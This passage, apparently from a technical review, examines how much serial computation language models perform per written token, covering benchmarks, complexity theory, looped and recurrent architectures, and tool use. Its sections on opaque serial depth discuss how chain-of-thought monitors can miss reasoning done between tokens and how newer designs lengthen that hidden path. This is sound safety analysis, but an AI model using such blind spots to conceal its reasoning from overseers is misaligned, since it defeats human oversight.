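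A second result covers longer chains and gives a much larger gap, but it rests on a simplification. It treats a chain of thought as a search in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point, and the search can only move to points it has already seen. The network consists of d junctions in a row, with two routes from each junction to the next, one of length l and the other of length 2l. The shortest way through has length ld. For any δ between 0 and 1,

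- a search of (1 + δ)2ld steps can succeed with probability at least 1 − exp(−δ²d/2);
- a search of at most (1 − δ)1.5ld steps succeeds with probability at most ½ + exp(−0.75δ²d).

With 100 junctions and δ = 0.3, a single search of 2.6ld steps succeeds about 99% of the time. A search of 1.05ld steps, which is longer than the shortest route, is right at most 50.12% of the time. Voting would require at least 30,000 of these shorter searches to reach two-thirds accuracy. A short search has to guess the shorter route at most junctions, and nothing at a junction indicates which one it is. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that transformers work within these restrictions.

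Their experiments are consistent with this, though. They trained four-layer transformers on networks with dead ends and one to five junctions. Some models learned from examples that listed only the shortest path, and others from examples that recorded a full search, including wrong turns. On the largest networks, models trained on full searches always found a valid path, while those trained on shortest paths never did. The success rate of the shortest-path models matched the probability that a random walker chooses correctly at every junction, which is 1 in 3 × 4^(d−1) for d junctions, or 1 in 768 for five. Taking the best of many attempts helped only as much as it would with independent random guesses. At that rate, an even chance of at least one success requires about 530 attempts, and each further junction multiplies that number by four.

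On the largest networks, one longer chain beat several shorter ones for any fixed total of tokens. This comparison is close to the test proposed in the first section, since it holds total computation constant and varies only how much of it is serial. Three language models with 32 billion parameters showed the same trend, but they needed about a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and used many of those to describe the approach. Once the chain was long enough, however, adding more chains became the more efficient way to improve. The team also chose the problem to favour long chains, so the size of the gap can't be carried over to other tasks.

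Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained models on their own successful answers. For networks with three junctions, the share of valid paths rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds, and the chains grew longer with each round. The initial examples had been too short for models with so few layers, and the further training moved the models towards a longer method with easier steps.

### Five benchmarks with and without a chain of thought

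The network and cup tasks are artificial. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested whether serial depth matters on ordinary benchmarks, using three models that do not reason at length unless asked to: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B (7B means 7 billion parameters). Each model answered 800 questions from each of four benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and ARC-Challenge (science questions), and wrote a short program for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval.

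In one condition the models had to answer directly, within 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. In the other they could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for direct answering and then for answering with a chain of thought.

| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
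| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written reasoning added 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics benchmarks and 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush had preregistered a prediction that it would reduce accuracy on MMLU, but it did not. The smallest model's score on HumanEval fell by 28.7 points, and this remains unexplained. HumanEval is a poor test of the idea because a model with 256 tokens can do a lot of computation while it writes the program.

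Memorised answers do not seem to explain the gains in mathematics. Kurtulush repeated the test on a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers in each problem, and the gains were still 60 to 65 points.

Kurtulush also sorted the questions within each benchmark by an estimate of their number of serial steps. For GSM8K this was the number of calculations in the official solution, and for MATH it was the number of equations. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model, in percent:

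| | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, chain of thought | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

Direct answers become much less accurate as the number of steps rises, whereas accuracy with a chain of thought hardly changes. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between benchmarks, because questions from the same benchmark differ less in other ways. But some groups are very small. Only 14 GSM8K questions have seven or more steps, so the 7.1% reported for them is one correct answer. The paper's similar gradient for HumanEval is best ignored, because its figures for direct answers would average about 16% over the whole benchmark, while the main results give 62.2%.

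A more basic problem is that the number of steps measures total work as well as depth, as the number of tools does in DynamicMCPBench. The gradient shows that additional steps hurt direct answers more than written ones, but not that the order of the steps makes them hard. The two conditions also differ in total computation, as Kurtulush acknowledges. Greenblatt's filler results partly address this problem, since they suggest that extra computation without written results produces only a small part of the gain.

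Kurtulush's classification of the benchmarks is weaker still. He assigned each benchmark one type of computation, such as chained calculation for GSM8K and the parity of a few bits for ARC, and derived its depth from that. When another language model classified individual questions, its labels matched his on 96% of GSM8K but only 1.5% of ARC. Overall agreement was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against a target of 0.7. The paper reports a correlation of 0.661 between a benchmark's assigned depth and its gain from reasoning, but the assigned depths take only two values, so the correlation adds little to the observation that reasoning helps most on mathematics.

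The paper also calls GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", meaning as hard as any problem in P. This is doubtful because an arithmetic formula can be rearranged so that its depth grows only as the logarithm of its length, which puts formula evaluation in a much lower class, around NC1. Feng and colleagues proved only that arithmetic is at least as hard as NC1, a much weaker claim than P-completeness. Complexity classes also describe how difficulty grows with input size, and GSM8K problems have only two to eight steps. The measured gains still stand, but they are not evidence about P-complete problems.

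### What recent models can do without writing

Kurtulush's models were small and already old in 2026. Larger models can do more without written reasoning. In Greenblatt's tests on competition problems, Claude 3 Haiku got 10% right when answering immediately, GPT-4.1 got 20%, Claude Opus 4 got 37% and Opus 4.5 got 45%. Older benchmarks are no longer suitable for such comparisons. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% on MATH and similar datasets without any reasoning, and that its accuracy was unrelated to the problems' difficulty, which suggests it had memorised them.

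Greenblatt also expressed the results in human working time. With five copies of the problem in the prompt, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. The time estimates are rough because they came from Opus 4.5 itself. Still, this is a very short time horizon for a model that solves nine in ten of the same problems when it can write out its reasoning.

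Questions that chain facts together are a cleaner test of depth, because each fact is easy to recall. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model has to find the age before it can find the element. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions like this one and 34% of three-hop questions. Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

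Both models' accuracy drops more on the third hop than a constant error rate would predict. If every hop succeeded independently at the same rate, a model that scored 60% on two hops would score 46% on three, and one that scored 31% would score 17%. The three-hop questions may rely on more obscure facts, which would also lower the scores. But the drop is what we would expect if each hop could start only after the previous one finished and the models were running out of layers.

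This ability seems to come late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch recalled birth years almost perfectly when the question needed one hop. When it needed two, only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, reached about 50%. They lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

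The number of hops a model can take in one pass also affects how deeply it can reason in writing. *Physics of Language Models* notes that taking two hops per written step instead of one could double the depth of reasoning possible in the same number of steps.

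## Architectures that compute longer between written tokens

Some newer designs let a model do more serial computation before it has to write a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare designs by their opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that does not pass through an interpretable output such as a written token. Their concern is safety, because a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can miss what the model works out between tokens. Opaque serial depth also limits how many steps of a task a model can do without writing them down, so it may help predict what models can do.

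### Counting depth in arithmetic operations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a network as a circuit with two kinds of gate. One kind combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, and the other applies a function to a single number. Each gate adds 1 to the depth. Unlike threshold gates, which can take many inputs, these gates take at most two, so summing n numbers requires a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

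Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying by weights | Adding in pairs | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

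The total is 9. Widening the layers adds few levels. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each of the two sums would take ten levels and the total would be 25. These totals are upper bounds, because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer levels. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable.

The same method gives these bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, when the text is T tokens long:

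| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The units are single arithmetic operations, so the 27B model can do far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning in one pass. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, or about 170 units per layer, and on some kinds of chain a layer may advance the reasoning by only one step.

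The figures also depend on the choice of gates. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives the same 1B model a depth of 1,954. It allows a gate to apply any function to two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several. Two models' depths are therefore comparable only if they were calculated by the same rules.

### Redwood Research's version

Sheffield and colleagues, working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mainly wanted a clearer rule for which outputs count as interpretable. Under their rule, the model must have learned to produce the outputs by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Later training must not add new kinds of output or make the model treat its tokens as a different kind of data. Developers also must not train the model by sending error signals backwards through the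 tokens, which could turn them into an arbitrary code.

Ordinary further training does not disqualify a chain of thought, even if the text becomes unreadable. A company can therefore calculate the depth before it trains the model, but a low depth doesn't guarantee a readable chain of thought.

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

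A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 that processes a text of about a million tokens has a serial depth of 80 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 7,120. Doubling the width adds only 320, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Depth therefore correlates strongly with layer count across open-weight models.

Depth has also grown slowly. In open-weight models, it rises roughly as the number of active parameters (those used for each token) to the power 0.26, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters has about twice the depth. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeded a depth of 17,000 in their units.

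Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are much deeper than the other models relative to their number of layers. Kimi-K3 uses a type of recurrent layer, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two long normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers. Each procedure adds about 100 units of depth, for a total of about 12,200, but handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard the DeepSeek result as a flaw in their definition, because it counts a long chain of trivial operations as much as a long chain of useful ones.

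### OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4

Opaque depth became a public issue around the start of September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model repeats some of its layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* that several safety researchers feared other companies would adopt the method and take it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and some of his colleagues replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible.

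Sheffield and colleagues quote a more specific statement from Pachocki, that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This rules out a model that reasons through thousands of unwritten passes. But outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth, so they can't use this ratio to calculate Astra's. Astra could also be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's models just before it, since those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

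Doubling the depth can matter a great deal or very little, depending on the chain of steps. In Merrill and Sabharwal's first construction for the five cups, going from 40 layers to 80 raises the limit from 256 shuffles to 262,144. If each step needs its own layer, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps the model can compute.

### Recurrent and looped layers

The designs below differ in how depth grows with the amount of text. The table compares them for a 60-layer model that generates 2,000 tokens or unwritten steps, not counting the prompt. The looped model runs its whole stack four times per token.

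| Design | Longest path between interpretable outputs, in layers | Longest path in the whole run, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 | 120,000 |
| Recurrent layers | about 2,060 | 120,000 |
| Looped transformer | 240 | 480,000 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 120,000 | 120,000 |

In a traditional recurrent network, each layer keeps a hidden state and updates it after every token, using the previous state. The second layer can work on the first token while the first layer works on the second, so the longest unwritten path for L layers and T tokens is about L + T steps rather than L × T, though it still grows with the length of the text. Liu and colleagues point out that such a network can follow the five cups through any number of shuffles with a constant number of layers, because its weights can store the table of how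 two shuffles combine. But the network must read the prompt one token at a time, which makes training slow.

Some newer recurrent layers avoid this drawback but lose most of the depth. Mamba, the best-known example, updates its state by a linear rule, so a program can calculate the state after a thousand tokens without first calculating the 999 before it. Liu and colleagues place Mamba in TC0 along with the transformer, so it probably cannot track the cups in one pass either. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, Mamba adds a logarithmic factor to the depth, and the layers in Kimi-K3 add somewhat more.

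A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times before writing the next token. Running the whole stack k times multiplies the depth by k without adding parameters. If k is fixed, the model still has constant depth and the TC0 bound still applies. The model can exceed the bound only if the number of loops grows with the size of the problem, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's second construction, which repeats one block of layers log₂ n times. Published models loop only a few times. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini sends each token through its middle layers three times.

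Some evidence that such extra depth improves performance on serial tasks comes from outside language. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which networks learned to control a simulated humanoid body. A network with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed one with 4 layers of width 4,096, although results from such a small controller may not reveal much about language models with dozens of layers.

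### Feeding hidden states back

Continuous latent reasoning, as in Meta's COCONUT, replaces written tokens for part of the run by feeding the model's final hidden vector back in as the next input. If nobody can interpret these vectors, a thousand such steps have a thousand times the opaque depth of one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make that assumption but note that it may be too strict, since researchers can sometimes translate hidden vectors into words.

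The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keeps the written token and feeds back the hidden vector alongside it. Let e be the vector for the token just written and h the final hidden vector from the previous pass. The next input is

W₁h ⊙ σ(W₂e),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each part of the hidden vector gets through.

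Wang and colleagues state that this feedback adds no asymptotic serial depth when the model generates text. With or without it, T tokens take T passes through L layers. The feedback only lets each pass send more information to the next. It still matters a great deal for a monitor, because the longest unwritten path in the table grows from 60 layers to 120,000.

It is less certain whether trained models use that path. True feedback would require training to go token by token, so Wang and colleagues approximate it with a few parallel passes over the whole text, each using the hidden vectors from the pass before. In training, 75% of the passes schedule used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, so a chain of unwritten results could span at most two token steps. After about three passes, further passes hardly changed the hidden vectors. This suggests that on ordinary text, three parallel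 passes give nearly the same result as feedback through thousands of tokens, and that the model has not learned to run long unwritten chains.

The feedback still helped. Billion-parameter models with feedback matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They did better on school mathematics and short programming problems than the same weights run without feedback, and they often wrote shorter reasoning. This is consistent with hidden vectors carrying some results that the model would otherwise have to write out, but the evidence is indirect. None of these tests varied the length of a chain while keeping the amount of work constant.

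In December 2026, Xiong and colleagues extended the idea by letting every attention or feedforward step read the previous token's results from its own level and all higher ones. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on 17 benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%, with about 1.1% more computation per generated token. They also found that the best layer to feed back is slightly before the last one. A simpler version, in which each step could read only its own level and the next three, kept 89% to 94% of the reduction in prediction error.

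### Why diffusion steps may add little depth

A diffusion model starts with noise and turns it into an answer over many steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, running these steps in sequence does not make the computation deeply serial. If the network that performs each step is in TC0, and the model solves a problem with high probability, then the problem is itself in TC0, however many steps the model takes.

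The proof uses an earlier bound on the gap between the model's distribution of answers and the correct one. After T steps the gap is at most

c × (d(log T)³/T + ε√(log T)).

Here c is a constant, ε is the network's average error in estimating which way to move at each noise level, and d is the dimension of the set of solutions, roughly the number of ways a correct output can vary. If d does not grow with the problem and ε is small enough, some fixed T brings the gap below one half. A fixed number of TC0 computations in sequence is still in TC0. A majority vote over many copies, which needs only threshold gates, then removes the remaining randomness.

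The result makes intuitive sense for a problem with one correct answer, because the right direction from any noisy starting point leads to that answer. A network that has learned these directions well has in effect solved the problem in a single pass, and the later steps only clean up the output.

On a hard serial problem, a shallow network may be unable to learn the directions, so ε is large and the theorem's bound no longer holds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained for some other objective could use its steps to carry out any computation. The theorem also assumes that d stays nearly constant. A diffusion language model that writes out its working may escape the limit, since larger problems need more working and d can grow with it. Still, existing models show little sign of using their steps serially. One that Liu and colleagues cite predicted text about equally well with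 32 steps and with 1,024.

A diffusion model's measured opaque depth depends on what it passes between steps. A model that passes only tokens has the depth of a single step, while one that also passes continuous vectors, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, is counted as much deeper. The theorem suggests that for some problems most of this extra depth does not add useful serial computation, so a high measured depth is best read as an upper bound on how much the model does.

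### Whether models use the depth they have

Standard transformers may not use all their layers. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) reviews earlier studies that removed or skipped many of a model's deeper layers with surprisingly little damage. One of these studies found that the second half of the layers mostly adjusts next-token probabilities and builds few new features. But these earlier studies tested models on single questions and short texts, not on agentic tasks.

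Cui and Luo therefore tested models on records of multi-turn research, programming and spreadsheet tasks. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. In the first turn of a programming task, most effects in Qwen3-30B-Thinking were weak and local. By the fourth turn, many layers depended strongly on earlier ones, and skipping a layer between about the 10th and the 45th had a much larger effect on later tokens. The pattern also appeared in other task samples and in a second model, Minimax.

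They interpret this as a response to harder reasoning, but the texts are also longer in later turns. The study has no comparison with equally long texts that need no planning. The measure of dependence between layers also records the largest change at any position, and a longer text has more positions where a large change could occur. Some of the increase may therefore come from length alone.

A second analysis estimated how many of its layers a model needs before its result settles. In the Qwen3 models, the direction of the hidden vector settled after about 40% of the layers, but the predicted tokens became stable only after 92% to 98%. In GLM-4.5-Air, the point at which the direction settled ranged from 28% of the layers on research tasks to 74% on programming and spreadsheet tasks. The late layers affect the output, but they may be refining a result more than taking further steps towards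 it. Cui and Luo did not compare successful runs with failed ones, so their results don't show whether agents that use more layers do better.

### When more depth per token matters

Greater depth per token mainly reduces how much a model has to write. If a task has a chain of 600 steps, a model that can take three steps per pass needs at least 200 tokens, while one that can take six needs at least 100. Agents routinely write thousands of tokens, so both models have enough serial computation for the task, and the deeper one has no advantage from depth alone.

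The advantage is real when a model must answer immediately or within a tight token limit. Feedback through hidden vectors might also help when an intermediate result is hard to put into words, because a vector can carry far more information than a token. Neither change reduces a task's interaction depth. In the clue hunt with locked files, a deeper model may solve each riddle with fewer written tokens, but it still has to open twelve files one after another.

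Opaque depth is therefore probably a weak predictor of success for an agent that can reason freely in writing. It should be more useful for predicting scores on tests that forbid written reasoning, and for judging how much of an agent's work a monitor can read.

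## Which tasks are inherently serial and what tools can take over

Some problems require many sequential steps whatever method a solver uses. "The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" (Liu et al.) argues that these include many practical problems, such as simulating physical systems and planning a series of decisions, and that extra parallel computation alone cannot solve them. But an agent can write and run a program to do some of the serial computation, so an inherently serial task can still be easy for it.

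### What counts as inherently serial

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve it. Polylogarithmic depth grows no faster than some fixed power of log n, where n is the length of the input. For an input of a million symbols, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400, so such a circuit might need 400 levels while the obvious method takes a million steps. A problem is inherently serial if a program can solve it in polynomial time but no such family of circuits can.

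This standard is much stricter than being too deep for one pass of a transformer. The five cups are probably outside TC0, but they count as parallel here because a solver can combine the shuffles in pairs. Finding a path through a network also counts as parallel. So does sorting, even though most people do it one item at a time. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes a method that compares every pair of items at once, then counts how many others each item exceeds. That count gives the item's place in the sorted list. With n² processors, sorting n items this way takes about log n steps.

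The hypothesis assumes that some polynomial-time problems are not parallel (TC ≠ P, where TC is the class of parallel problems). Most theorists believe this, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved it, or even the weaker claim that TC0 differs from P. If the assumption is false, no polynomial-time problem is inherently serial in this sense.

### Running Rule 110

Researchers usually show that a problem is inherently serial, given the assumption, by proving it P-complete. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be converted into it by a simple procedure. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. The standard example is finding the output of a given circuit on a given input. Other problems in P can be converted into this one because any polynomial-time program can be rewritten as a circuit of polynomial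 size.

Rule 110 is an even simpler example. It acts on a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and updates all of them at once. As Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes it, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same. These are the first steps from a row with a single 1, with nothing but 0s beyond its edges:

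| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 |

Each row depends on the one before, so the obvious method of finding the row after t steps has depth t, but that alone doesn't make the problem serial. Under a different rule, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If k is a power of two, k steps of this rule have the same effect as one step that uses the cells k places away. A solver can therefore get to step 1,000 in six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8.

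Rule 110 almost certainly has no shortcut of that kind. Cook showed that it can imitate any Turing machine if the starting row encodes the machine and its tape, but his construction needed exponentially more steps than the machine, which was too many to establish P-completeness. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, describe how they reduced the slowdown from exponential to polynomial, and conclude that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. Their theorem requires the input to give t as t separate marks, so that running the rule for t steps takes polynomial time in the length of the input.

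A solver does not have to simulate every step of a cellular automaton in sequence, though Liu and colleagues infer that it does. A cell's value ten steps later depends only on the 21 cells centered on its position, so a solver can take ten steps at once by using a table with 2²¹ entries, about two million. P-completeness makes polylogarithmic depth very unlikely, but it allows the depth to be reduced by a constant factor and possibly more. This matters for forecasting because a factor of ten may decide whether a model can complete a chain.

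### How strong the other cases are

Liu and colleagues put forward four kinds of problem as inherently serial. The support for them is uneven.

| Kind of problem | Support | Status if TC ≠ P |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | Rule 110 and some other rules are P-complete | Proved for those rules |
| Many-body mechanics | Colliding balls can imitate any computer | Argued |
| Sequential decisions | Theorems about planning | Proved for particular families |
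| Mathematical questions | Resemblance to arithmetic circuits | Argued by analogy |

The argument about mechanics goes back to Fredkin and Toffoli, who in 1982 designed a computer made only of billiard balls that bounce off each other and off walls. If moving balls can carry out any computation, predicting where they end up should be as serial as computation in general. This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues do not prove it for their version of the problem, which requires predicting positions only to a fixed precision. Many physical systems can be predicted without simulating each step. For example, a formula gives the position of one ball bouncing between two walls at any future time.

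The argument has also been extended to video prediction. A model that tracks every object's position and speed needs to compute only one step to predict the next frame. If it loses track of an object that goes out of view, it has to replay the object's motion from when it was last visible. The same probably applies to an agent working on a changing system. It can continue from good notes on the current state, but without them it may have to reconstruct a long history.

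Liu and colleagues point out that the solution to a school math word problem is a graph of dependent calculations, much like an arithmetic circuit, and that evaluating such circuits is P-complete. Any arithmetic circuit could be written as a very long word problem in which each person's number of apples is the sum or product of other people's. But this shows only that the hardest possible word problems are serial, and it has little bearing on the short questions in GSM8K.

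The cited experiments on mathematics are more relevant to real models. On four competition-level benchmarks, longer chains of reasoning scored higher than a majority vote over several answers with the same total number of tokens. On PhD-level science questions, the score kept rising with longer reasoning but levelled off with voting. These results show that voting is a poor substitute for a longer chain. Other ways of using parallel computation might do better, since voting only chooses among finished answers.

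### Planning with and without chance

Theorists usually model sequential decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state s and chooses an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The standard method works backwards from the last step:

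Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

Here Vₜ(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s at time t, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Each value depends on the values at the next time step, so planning N steps ahead this way takes N rounds of computation.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, that finding the best policy is P-complete, but that a parallel method can solve the problem very fast if actions have certain outcomes. Without chance, a solver can combine stretches of time in pairs. Let Bₖ(s, s′) be the highest reward for getting from s to s′ in k steps. Then

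B₂ₖ(s, s″) = max over s′ of [ Bₖ(s, s′) + Bₖ(s′, s″) ],

and planning 1,024 steps ahead takes ten rounds. With chance, a stretch can end in several different states. The best plan for it depends on how much each of those states is worth, and the solver can't know this before it has planned the later steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the P-completeness result as a reason to expect that a network of limited depth will struggle to plan much in a single forward pass.

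Liu and colleagues add a theorem about deterministic decision problems. The agent sees a circuit C of AND and OR gates, along with its input, and a chain of k gates that all output 1. Once the agent picks a gate from one circuit, the other disappears, and the agent may then pick more gates from the one that remains. Its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picked, or zero if any gate it picked outputs 0. The maximum reward is k from the chain and d from C, where d is the depth of the deepest gate in C that outputs 1.

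The agent's first choice therefore gives an estimate of d. For example, if the agent's policy always earns at least half the best possible reward, and the agent prefers C to a chain of 32 gates but prefers a chain of 64 gates to C, then d must be between 16 and 128. An algorithm can try chains of every length in parallel, so a low-depth policy would give a low-depth way to estimate d to within a constant factor. Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that this estimation is P-complete. So if TC ≠ P, every policy that a shallow circuit can compute earns an arbitrarily small share of the best reward in some of these environments.

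This is compatible with the 1987 result that planning without chance is easy to parallelise, because the two problems describe their states differently. The 1987 method needs a list of all states, and its tables cover every pair of them. In the circuit game, a state is a set of chosen gates, so a circuit with 100 gates can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ states. The *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* by Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues shows that planning problems range from highly parallelisable to needing exponential memory, depending on the type of policy and the representation. A computer's file system also has far too many states to list, so the circuit game, though artificial, is closer to an agent's situation in this respect than the 1987 setting is.

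Training is one way around the theorem. Liu and colleagues note that a long serial learning process can discover a good policy, which the trained model may then be able to apply in few steps.

### Typical cases, rough answers and harder problems

P-completeness is about a problem's hardest inputs. Greenlaw and colleagues write that a fast parallel solution "to every instance" is probably not possible, but a method that solves most instances may still exist. For example, Rule 110 is trivial to predict from a row of 0s because the row never changes. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may cover most of the cases people meet in practice, and call for experiments that vary the ratio of serial to parallel computation on real tasks. Until there are such experiments, we can infer little about the average office or programming task from proofs of P-completeness.

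A rough answer may also need less depth than an exact one. For example, a planner can look a fixed number of steps ahead and estimate the value of everything after that. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of reformulation, but it doesn't always help. Estimating d in the circuit game to within any constant factor is still P-complete, and so is approximating the solution of a linear program. Many tasks people give agents also have no useful rough answer, such as writing a program that has to compile before it can run.

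For problems harder than P, the total amount of computation is usually the obstacle. Trying all 2⁸⁰ keys of a cipher requires very little serial depth, because each attempt is independent, but it would still take far too long. Liu and colleagues therefore apply their hypothesis mainly to problems inside P. This exclusion may matter for agents, because an agent on an unfamiliar computer can usually see only part of the state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* also shows that planning under this condition is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and so probably outside P. Finding the best plan may therefore require too much total computation, whatever the serial depth.

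### Handing the chain to a program

A hash function turns any input into a short string that looks random. Suppose a task is to hash a word, then hash the result, and so on for a million rounds. Nobody knows a way to get the last value without computing the ones before it, so if each hash counts as one operation, the work and the computational depth are both a million. With the common SHA-256 function, a model that tried this in its chain of thought would have to write about 64 million characters for the results alone, and far more for the working. But an agent with a terminal can do the task at an interaction depth of one, by writing a loop of a few lines that an ordinary computer will finish in a second or so.

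The model then has to do only the reasoning needed to write the program, and that reasoning can be very short even when the chain is very long. The same holds for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a few lines of code can print a million moves. It also holds for Rule 110, the circuit game and planning with known probabilities, because the rules and starting data are available from the beginning. Mathematical questions are a mixed case because a program can do the calculations, but someone has to find the approach first.

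So a proof that a problem is inherently serial is poor evidence that an agent with code execution will fail at it. The computer still has to run the steps in order, and extra processors don't help. At a million hashes a second, a chain of 10¹² hashes takes over eleven days. But few tasks contain calculations of that size, and the delay is unrelated to the model's abilities.

A tool can take over a chain only if the model uses it for that, and one model in the calibration runs by Huang and colleagues did not. Each step in those runs was easy and needed only one short command, so the runs don't show how often models write a correct program for a long and complicated chain.

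### What a program cannot take over

Huang and colleagues note that a batch of commands can contain loops and branches, but only for outcomes that the model listed in advance, because the model takes no part while the batch runs. Suppose an agent upgrades a database and the new version fails to start. If the agent expects one of three common errors, it can include a repair for each in the upgrade script. But if the error involves an unfamiliar setting, the agent has to read the message before it can write the repair, which takes another turn.

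Listing more outcomes in the script helps only up to a point. If each of six steps can fail in ten foreseeable ways and each repair depends on all the failures before it, a complete script needs up to a million branches. An agent can sometimes avoid writing all these branches by having the script call a second language model to read the errors and write the repairs. The agent then takes fewer turns, but the second model still has to handle the errors one after another.

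### Counting rounds of queries

The theory of adaptive complexity fits this situation. It measures how many rounds of questions a solver needs. *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) calls an algorithm r-adaptive if it asks all its questions in r rounds and no question depends on the answer to another in the same round. Each round may contain any polynomial number of questions. Adaptive complexity does not count the calculation between rounds, which is what circuit depth measures.

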